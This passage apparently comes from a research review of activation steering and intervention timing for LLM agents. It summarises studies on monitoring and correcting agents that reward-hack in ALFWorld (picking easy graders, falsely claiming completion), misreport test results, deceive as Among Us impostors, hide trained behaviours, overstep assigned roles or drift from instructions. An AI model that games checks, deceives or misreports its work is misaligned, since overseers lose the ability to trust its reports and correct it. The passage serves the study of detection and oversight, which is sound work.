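The height of a robot's arm is a good feedback signal because a sensor can read it immediately and steering can change it only by moving the arm. Honesty has no such sensor. The projection onto an honesty vector is available at every token, but adding the vector raises the projection directly, whether or not the agent becomes more honest. A program could measure the projection before adding the vector or use a separate classifier, but Lampinen and colleagues show that the meaning of a direction can also reverse during a conversation.

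For agents, a better measure may be how well their reports match their tool logs. If an agent reports that all tests passed and the log shows three failures, the error is clear, and detecting it doesn't require the model's activations. This works only for claims that a program can check. The program also has to check the report before releasing it, or the correction comes too late.

Harmlessness is harder because serious harm is rare and may be irreversible. A controller that responds only after a harmful action would not prevent the first one. Counting attempts blocked by a permission system would give earlier warning. Without that count, the controller needs a prediction of what the agent is about to do.

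Wilhelm and Kao (2026) tested such predictions in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*. They fine-tuned Qwen models on ordinary examples, reward-hacking examples or mixtures of the two. Their agents did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text environment that the researchers had modified to include ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. A classifier scored how much each model's activations resembled reward hacking.

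A model's average activation score was a poor guide to how often it cheated. The model trained only on reward hacking had the highest average score, 0.97, but only 1.9 percent of its actions were exploits. A model trained on a mixture scored 0.89, and 45 percent of its actions were exploits. When Wilhelm and Kao used the activation scores to flag the riskiest fifth of steps across all the Qwen models, they caught 68 percent of the exploits that came next. Exploits were rare, so only about one in twelve flagged steps was followed by one.

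Adding context improved predictions of bad actions in general. Activation scores alone ranked a step before a bad action above other steps 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Adding the model's uncertainty and facts about the situation, such as its previous action, raised this to 67 percent. That may be accurate enough to trigger mild steering that does little harm when it isn't needed, but not to stop a run.

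### Steering against cheating

Wilhelm and Kao also steered the agents away from the reward-hacking direction, either all the time or only when a score passed a threshold. Always-on steering at a strength of 0.25 worked on some models. The score earned by cheating without completing the task fell by 2.2 points on the model that cheated in 45 percent of its actions, and by 0.8 points on a model trained on a mixture with less reward hacking.

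Threshold-triggered steering gave uneven results, as expected if the trigger doesn't predict when the model will act on its tendency to cheat. Wilhelm and Kao don't report how long the steered runs lasted or how steering affected success on the real task, so the steered agents could have cheated less only because they got less done.

Meek and colleagues' results with coding agents are stronger evidence, because steering nearly eliminated cheating over runs of up to 120 turns and barely changed how many of the original problems the agents solved.

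### Impostors that tell the truth

Herbster and colleagues tested honesty steering in Among Us, a game where lying is part of the task. Two impostors try to avoid discovery while the crewmates discuss who the impostors are. The researchers steered only the impostors, using their two threshold rules, StTP and StMP. With Llama 3.3 70B playing all the roles, the crewmates' win rate rose from 49 percent to 95 percent with StTP and to 80 percent with StMP. The win rate also rose with Qwen3.6-27B.

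These effects are large in a setting where the agents take many turns and have a reason to deceive. But the win rate doesn't measure honesty directly, because impostors can also lose by playing badly. Herbster and colleagues say their rules cause no measurable loss of ability. Yet with the same honesty vector, StTP had reduced this Llama model's MMLU accuracy far more than StMP had, so 80 percent is the safer estimate of the effect of honesty alone. The researchers don't report how many turns a game lasts or whether honesty changed during play.

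In a second test, an investigator agent tried to discover behaviours that researchers had trained other models to hide. It succeeded in 42 to 44 percent of cases without steering, and in 83 to 91 percent when it could steer the model it was questioning towards honesty. The steered model only answered the investigator's questions, so the test shows that steering is a useful tool for an agent, but not that it can control one.

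### Steering a procedure

Zhao and colleagues use steering to improve an agent's skill instead of its honesty. They collect 16 attempts at each training task and compare the activations from successful and failed attempts, or from useful steps and mistakes within one failed attempt. For a new task, the system finds eight similar training tasks and combines their activation differences into a vector, which it adds at three layers for every generated token.

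The system chooses a vector based on how long the task is likely to take. If successful attempts at similar tasks were more than 1.5 times as long as the benchmark's average, the system uses the vector from individual mistakes, because long runs often fail through local errors such as loops. Otherwise, it uses the vector from whole attempts.

The vector stays the same throughout a run, but a limit on the strength keeps the next-token predictions from moving too far from the unsteered ones. The formula allows the program to reset this limit at each token. However, the timing results list the search for the right strength separately from generation and show no extra delay per token, so the program may reset the limit less often.

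ALFWorld runs lasted up to 50 turns. Runs in WebShop, a simulated online shop, lasted up to 15. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B:

| Method | ALFWorld, success | WebShop, average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 39.6% | 46.3 |
| CAA, one vector for all tasks | 47.0% | 20.7 |
| Task-specific steering | 56.7% | 48.2 |
| Written workflow | 62.7% | 48.9 |
| Written workflow and task-specific steering | 66.4% | 53.9 |

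A single vector for all tasks helped in ALFWorld but cut the WebShop reward by more than half. The task-specific vectors avoided this loss, though the limit on strength may be part of the reason. Written instructions did better than steering alone, and combining the two did best. With Qwen3-4B, steering raised success in ALFWorld from 53.0 to 61.2 percent when the agent already had a written workflow.

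The result suggests that steering can help an agent carry out instructions it has already read, but it doesn't show that every stage needs the same steering. Zhao and colleagues name the constant vector as a limitation, since an agent needs to behave differently when searching for an object than when putting it away.

### Keeping agents to their roles

When one agent hands work to another, the program can switch steering vectors. Yang and colleagues give each role its own vector, which is the average activation with the role's instruction minus the average without it. They also train a classifier for each role to estimate the probability p that the agent is overstepping that role. At every generated token, the method adds the role vector multiplied by α × p. In one example, p began to rise before a code reviewer agent started rewriting the code.

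They compared this method with constant steering and with an on-off rule that steers when p is above 0.5. These are the results for ChatDev, a simulated software company, running on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Steering | Tasks with overstepping | Overstepping contributions | Quality | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 987 | 0.755 | 341 s |
| Constant | 5.9% | 93 | 0.821 | 207 s |
| On-off | 9.8% | 151 | 0.822 | 237 s |
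| Scaled by probability | 7.8% | 132 | 0.838 | 211 s |

All three methods helped a great deal. Constant steering prevented the most overstepping because it didn't depend on a detector that could miss a case. But it occasionally made agents that were already keeping to their roles produce meaningless text. Its quality score was slightly lower, though it still achieved about four fifths of the adaptive method's quality gain.

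Since p is at most 1, the adaptive method also steers less in total if both methods use the same α. Weaker constant steering might have closed the remaining gap.

Steering also shortened the runs by reducing duplicated work. The adaptive method cut the average number of tokens per task from 37,700 to 24,300. An agent run, unlike a single answer, can therefore offset the overhead of steering by using fewer tokens.

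### Knowing when to stop

Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, found that agents operating phone apps usually click something even when the task is impossible, such as clicking a red button when every button on the screen is blue. To address this, they prompt the agent to check that the task is feasible and steer it with a vector that pushes towards ending the run. They add the vector only if the activations resemble those from one of two kinds of impossible task.

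The gate is essential here because unnecessary steering towards stopping can end the run, whereas extra steering towards politeness may do little harm. Without the gate, success on feasible tasks fell from 70.8 to 46.2 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 76.8 to 29.2 percent for another agent, UI-TARS.

In most of the tests, which scored a single step, the method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success on impossible tasks from 11 to 70 percent. Huang and colleagues also built 50 longer tasks in which the problem became apparent only after several steps, for example when the agent reached a page and the item wasn't there. Success on these rose from 2 percent to 12 percent with the prompt alone, and to 36 percent with the prompt and steering.

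The gap between 70 and 36 percent shows how poorly a single-step score can predict success over a run. In the longer tasks, the agent had to reach the right page and then notice the problem in a context unlike the single screens used to set the gate. The test also included 50 feasible tasks. The reported averages imply that success on these fell only slightly, from about 50 to 48 percent, so the gate doesn't seem to have caused many false stops.

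### How long the tested runs were

Only some of these experiments tested steering over long runs:

| Study | Length of runs | When steering was on |
|---|---|---|
| Babu and colleagues | 900 steps, each a separate prediction | Every step |
| Meek and colleagues | Up to 120 turns | All reasoning tokens, or those past a limit |
| Zhao and colleagues | Up to 50 turns in ALFWorld, 15 in WebShop | Every generated token |
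| Yang and colleagues | About 24,000 to 32,000 tokens per steered task, across a team | Every generated token |
| Herbster and colleagues | Among Us: not stated. Conversations: 5 or 10 turns | Tokens below a threshold |
| Wilhelm and Kao | Not stated | Every token, or when a score was high |
| Huang and colleagues | Mostly one step, plus 100 longer tasks | When the gate detected a conflict |

The coding and ALFWorld experiments are the best evidence that steering can stay on for dozens of turns without ruining an agent's work. The robot runs had more steps, but OpenVLA kept no context from one step to the next, so repetitive text and altered cache entries could not build up.

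None of these studies tested brief steering over a whole run, either once at the beginning or at the start of every step. They also mostly report one score per run, which doesn't show when control weakened. A useful experiment would compare both kinds of brief steering with weak constant steering and record the behaviour at every step. Halfway through, the program would reprocess the context without steering in some runs and replace it with a summary in others. A drop in control after reprocessing would show that the behaviour had depended on the cached states, while a drop only after the summary would suggest that it had depended on the exact text of the context.

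## Choosing the step at which to intervene

At each step of a run, a program can either intervene or let the agent continue. Intervening at every step would disturb runs that are going well, but waiting for a clear failure may make it too late to save the run. To judge a decision, a researcher needs to know how the run would have ended with and without the intervention, but an ordinary log records only the outcome of the option that was taken.

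### Replaying a run from every step

In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li and colleagues obtained both endings by replaying recorded runs. They repeated the first t steps of a finished run, inserted one message and let the agent continue to the end. The outcome of intervening at step t is the change in the final score:

Δ(t) = score with a message after step t − score of the original run

They did this at every step except the last, with each of the four kinds of message described earlier, producing about 82,000 continuations of 1,864 runs. The agents were Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, and the main benchmark was AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. A task counts as solved only if the apps end in a state that passes every test. Without help, Gemma solved 69.0 percent of the 258 tasks and Qwen solved 65.5 percent.

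| Message | Who writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | The agent's own model | What is confirmed and what is missing, with an instruction to reflect before every later action |
| Critic feedback | A critic that checks the work in a restored copy of the apps | A critique and a corrected action, or nothing if it finds no fault |
| Stronger model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | The next action, to run unchanged |
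| Guidance from past failures | The agent's own model, with notes on other failed tasks | A diagnosis and up to three next actions, followed by the notes |

All four did harm. In runs that had originally succeeded, a message at a random step lowered the average score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen. Some of this drop may be chance, since a successful run's score can only stay the same or fall when the run is repeated, with or without a message.

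Li and colleagues then tested 14 measures of the agent's uncertainty, all computed from its token probabilities. Together, the measures detected failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73, meaning that at best, a random failing run was scored as more likely to fail than a random successful one 73 percent of the time.

The measures that best detected failure were not the best at finding the step at which to intervene. Rankings of the measures on these two abilities had a correlation of −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen. The most consistent guide to the step was the probability the model gave to its own step being correct, which was among the worst failure detectors for Gemma. Even this measure was weak at ordering the steps within a failed run. For guidance from past failures, its median rank correlation with the measured outcomes was 0.15, and every measure had a negative correlation in at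 least a quarter of runs.

Suppose an agent's uncertainty is constant within each run but higher on hard tasks than on easy ones. Its uncertainty could identify the failing runs perfectly without giving any information about at which step to intervene.

The best step also depended on the message. Within a run, the rankings of steps under different kinds of message were only weakly correlated (0.02 to 0.19). The best step was not usually the one with the mistake. In runs that a message could save, intervening helped most at steps in the middle, while the first step judged wrong tended to be in the last third.

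Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor, VoS, to predict the measured outcomes from all 14 measures. VoS sends guidance drawn from past failures only when the predicted gain passes a threshold. They set this threshold to limit how many successful training runs VoS would disturb. VoS can act during a run, or go back to its chosen step after the run has finished. The next table gives each benchmark's own score in percent.

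| Benchmark and agent | No intervention | VoS during the run | VoS afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 71.1 | 78.4 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 65.6 | 67.1 |

The average gain is 7.8 points, but nearly half of the total gain comes from Qwen on ALFWorld, and without it the average is 4.9. On AppWorld, sending one message in every run lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points, so leaving some runs alone mattered there.

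To measure how much of the gain comes from rerunning alone, Li and colleagues went back to the same steps, let the agent continue without a message, and subtracted the resulting change. When VoS intervened during the run on AppWorld, it still gained 5.1 points for Gemma after this subtraction but lost 0.1 for Qwen, so the messages themselves did not help Qwen in that setting.

### The break-even point

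Suppose intervening gains 0.20 on a run that would have failed and costs 0.05 on a run that would have succeeded. If p is the chance of failure, the expected change in success is

0.20 × p − 0.05 × (1 − p)

This is zero at p = 0.05 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 20 percent.

| Runs in 100 that would fail | Saved | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4.5 | −2.5 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5 | +7.5 |

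*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule: intervening helps only if the probability of failure, p, exceeds d/(r + d), where r is the recovery rate and d is the disruption rate. The paper's experiments show how much these two rates can matter. A small critic trained to predict failure reached an AUROC of 0.94. When it put the risk of failure above 60 percent, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

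On HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64 percent of questions correctly without the critic and 35 to 39 percent with it. GLM-4.7 lost at most four points. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would have succeeded immediately. A rollback this early often made the agent abandon a correct answer and start an unnecessary search, which triggered further interventions.

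ALFWorld, where Qwen3-8B usually fails, gave the opposite result. In a 50-task pilot, the failure rate was about 89 percent, r was 12 percent and d was 56 percent. The failure rate was above the break-even point of 82 percent, so the rule predicted a small gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, warnings did raise success, from 5.8 to 8.6 percent. The estimate of d is rough, though, because only about one pilot run in ten succeeded without the critic.

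A simple timing rule did about as well as the learned critic. When Vasudev and colleagues allowed interventions only after step 5, Qwen3-8B scored 53 percent on HotPotQA, compared with 51 or 54 percent with the critic, depending on the threshold, and 57 percent with no intervention. Even perfect knowledge of which runs would fail would have raised the three agents' scores by only four to eight points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better answer would have raised them by seven to eleven points.

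### Why a good alarm can mistime a correction

The break-even rule uses average values of r and d. A program that intervenes whenever predicted risk passes 20 percent applies those averages at every step, but two states with the same risk can need different actions.

Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance of failing from each of two states, so a perfectly accurate risk score is the same for both. Handing the task to a stronger model costs 0.1, where a success is worth 1. In one state, the stronger model would succeed 70 percent of the time, so the handover gains 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.4. In the other, it would succeed only as often as the agent, so the handover loses 0.1.

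Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, found that this happens often. They replayed ALFWorld runs and compared three actions from the same state: continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. Where the predicted risk was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46 percent of cases and quitting in 48 percent. Better calibration can't separate these cases, because it changes the predicted risks without changing their order. Recalibrating the agent's confidence cut the calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't improve the decisions based on that confidence.

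They then changed only what the model learned to predict, keeping the same inputs and type of model. Regret, the average utility lost compared with the best action, was 0.51 when the model predicted failure and 0.09 when it predicted the value of handing over. In a live test on 300 new tasks, a controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over to GPT-5.4 in 35 percent of runs and succeeded in 45 percent. A controller triggered by predicted failure handed over in 48 percent and succeeded in 37 percent.

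A handover can fix runs that a brief correction could not. Zhang and colleagues found little difference between the controllers on two reasoning benchmarks where the agent only checked and rewrote its own answer.

Some detectors may also look accurate because they recognise hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. For coding agents, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends a similar check and proposes scoring an alarm by whether the action it triggers, such as a second attempt, rescues the run. Difficulty can help decide which tasks to give a stronger model, but it doesn't change from step to step, so it can't show when to intervene within a run.

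Alarms can still save computation by stopping bad runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty* describes a system that restarts unpromising runs and uses 14.6 to 20.4 percent fewer tokens, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The system has to recognise a failing run, but not find the step at which a correction would rescue it.

### A steering agent trained on outcomes

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model to correct goal drift, in which a temporary subgoal takes over from the overall goal. In the paper's example, a search agent identifies the actress it needs in its first search but then runs three more searches on the same film.

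Their steering agent is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model supervising a search agent built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. After each step, it reads the goal and the record of the run so far, and makes a quick yes-or-no prediction about whether to intervene. If v is the probability of "yes" and τ the threshold, it intervenes with probability

odds(v) / (odds(v) + odds(τ)), where odds(x) = x / (1 − x)

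With a threshold of 0.8, a v of 0.6 leads to an intervention 27 percent of the time, and a v of 0.9 leads to one 69 percent of the time. The steering agent reasons at length and writes its guidance only when there is an intervention.

To train the steering agent, Shen and colleagues return to states from earlier runs and let the search agent finish from each one, both with several different pieces of guidance and with none. The steering agent learns to write guidance that leads to a higher final score than the average of all these attempts, and to rank states by how much guidance changes that score.

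That ranking does not account for the direction of the change. A state where guidance lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.4 ranks as high as one where it raises the score from 0.4 to 0.7. Good timing therefore depends on the steering agent also learning to write helpful guidance.

Shen and colleagues compared steering during the run with planning before it and checking the answer at the end, all using the same 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows average F1, which measures the overlap between an answer and the correct one, across seven question-answering benchmarks. Steering intervened about once per task.

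| Supervision | F1, untrained | F1, trained | Search agent's turns, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | – | 6.4 |
| Planning first | 43.7 | 45.9 | 8.8 |
| Checking at the end | 41.6 | 44.9 | 6.8 |
| Steering during the run | 44.5 | 49.4 | 6.2 |

Training more than tripled the gain from steering, and the search agent finished in slightly fewer turns. The turn counts exclude the steering agent's work, so total compute may not have fallen. The trained model also worked with search agents not used in its training. With Llama 3.1 8B, F1 rose from 33.1 to 48.9 and turns fell from 11.8 to 9.4.

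More frequent steering increased the gain, which reached 17.1 points at the highest frequency. This is compatible with the evidence for intervening rarely, because the search agent often fails, leaving much to recover and less to spoil. The newer supervising model may also be contributing some of the solution.

In a team of five agents, an untrained steering agent that intervened at every handoff lowered F1 by 7.1 points and raised the number of turns from 9.2 to 24.1. With training, F1 rose by 5.3 points and the number of turns was 11.9. All these runs were short, so they provide little evidence about when to intervene in runs of hundreds of steps.

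### Reminders at fixed intervals or after a trigger

A reminder every n steps needs no detector. It makes sense if drift is common and predictable. There is evidence that agents drift even when nobody attacks them. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) builds on 2025 experiments in which several models drifted from their goals in simulated stock trading.

Models stop following some instructions much sooner than others. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models a debugging task with eight formatting rules, some of them requirements and others prohibitions. Between turns 5 and 16, Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73 to 33 percent, while it included a required incident number every time. Part of this difference may arise because every earlier reply contains the incident number, which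 the model can copy.

Gamage recommends restating the rules before compliance falls below 50 percent. Compliance fell that far after about 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and 11 for Mistral, while Gemma 4 31B hardly ever broke a rule, so no single interval suits every model. An interval based on that cut-off is also too long for a serious safety rule, because the model may already be breaking the rule in half its replies.

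Counting tokens may work better than counting turns for scheduling reminders. In Gamage's data, failures increased with the number of tokens in the context, while the number of turns made almost no difference. One long tool result could therefore use up most of the interval between reminders. The interval may not have to keep shrinking, though. *Drift No More?* found that drift levelled off, including on a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and that reminders lowered the level at which it settled.

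Triggered reminders are meant to arrive when relevant. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent with eight event detectors that insert short reminders just before likely mistakes. It argues that repeating the whole system prompt every few turns wastes tokens on instructions the agent doesn't currently need. *OPRD* (2026) uses only triggers that a program can observe without knowing the right answer, and inserts nothing if no reminder qualifies.

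A failed test is a clear trigger. In *REM* (2026), a coding agent starts with a summary of earlier experience. After its first genuine test failure, it also gets a detailed record of a related task, but only for one turn. The agent solved 27.6 percent of 99 tasks, compared with 24.9 percent without memory, and used 17 percent fewer tokens. The gain is only about three tasks, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the record's timing from that of its content.

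*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of timing in agents. A second model keeps notes on the run, checks after every step whether the agent is about to forget something, and either sends a reminder or does nothing. On 85 command-line tasks, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 37.6 to 45.9 percent.

Giving a reminder at every step, rather than selectively, made little difference in a separate test on customer-service tasks. Selective reminders scored higher, 64.3 to 63.5 percent, when the three subject areas were weighted equally, but reminders at every step scored higher, 61.5 to 61.2 percent, when all tasks were weighted equally. The notes and the wording may therefore matter more than the timing of the reminders.

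Triggered timing was no better than fixed timing in the most direct comparison of the two, which used conversations instead of agent runs. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* had models play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Fixed reminders came after turns 8, 16 and 24. Triggered reminders could come after every fourth turn from the 8th to the 24th, if the ratings had drifted far enough from their starting values. Repeating the full persona reduced drift by 35 to 38 percent, and a short reminder reduced it by 22 to 27 percent.

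Instructions that targeted the specific behaviours that had drifted reduced drift by 87 percent. That figure probably overstates the effect, because the model writing the instructions saw the same ratings the researchers used to measure drift. The researchers also tested these instructions only with triggered timing. Still, the result suggests a monitor may be more useful for choosing what a reminder contains than when to send it.

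### From messages to steering vectors

The best evidence on timing comes from inserted messages, and only part of it applies to activation steering. The break-even rule holds for any intervention, and the harm to runs that would have succeeded always needs to be measured. The best steps for intervening and the values of r and d probably don't carry over to steering, since the best steps differed even between kinds of message.

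A message can include the reason a test failed, while a steering vector can only push an agent towards a behaviour such as caution. Their effects also persist differently because a vector adds no words of its own to the context.

A researcher could use the same replay design to measure which steps are best for applying a vector, by restoring a run to step t, steering the agent for that step only, and then letting it finish unsteered. Li and colleagues' control without a message would be just as important here. None of the agent experiments with activation steering described earlier used this replay design.

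The closest evidence concerns single decisions. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) audits steering at the point where a model chooses whether to call a tool, ask for missing information, answer directly or decline. A classifier detects activations associated with a particular mistake, such as calling a tool when the model should decline, and the system then steers against that mistake at one layer.

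With four options, leaving the wrong action doesn't guarantee reaching the right one. Li and Li therefore recorded where every decision ended up, including decisions that had been correct before steering. The results for Phi-3.5-mini were:

| Before steering | After steering | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 107 |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 46 |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 47 |
| Correct | Still correct | 41 |
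| Correct | Wrong | 52 |

Steering corrected 107 of the 200 wrong decisions it touched (r = 53.5 percent) and spoiled 52 of the 93 correct ones (d = 55.9 percent), for a net gain of 55 correct decisions. By the break-even rule, steering at these rates helps on balance only if more than 51 percent of the decisions it touches would otherwise be wrong. Here the share was 68 percent. The same vector and classifier could do net harm in an agent that made fewer mistakes.

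Even with the classifier's confidence threshold raised to 0.9, steering turned more than half of the correct decisions it was applied to into incorrect ones. The classifier could recognise a state associated with the mistake, but its confidence didn't predict which correct decisions would stay correct under steering.

Li and Li then applied a stricter test to three other models, with the settings fixed in advance. They claimed that steering repaired decisions only for Qwen3-8B, where 38 of the 52 decisions it changed ended in the right action and it broke no correct decisions. However, steering was applied to only six correct decisions, too few to show that it was safe for them. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 9B, 58 and 63 percent of the changed decisions, respectively, ended in the right action, but the samples were too small to rule out a rate below 50 percent.

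Even in the accepted case, the intervention repairs only one decision in the run. The model still has to fill in the tool call correctly and use the result, and the audit ends before the tool runs.
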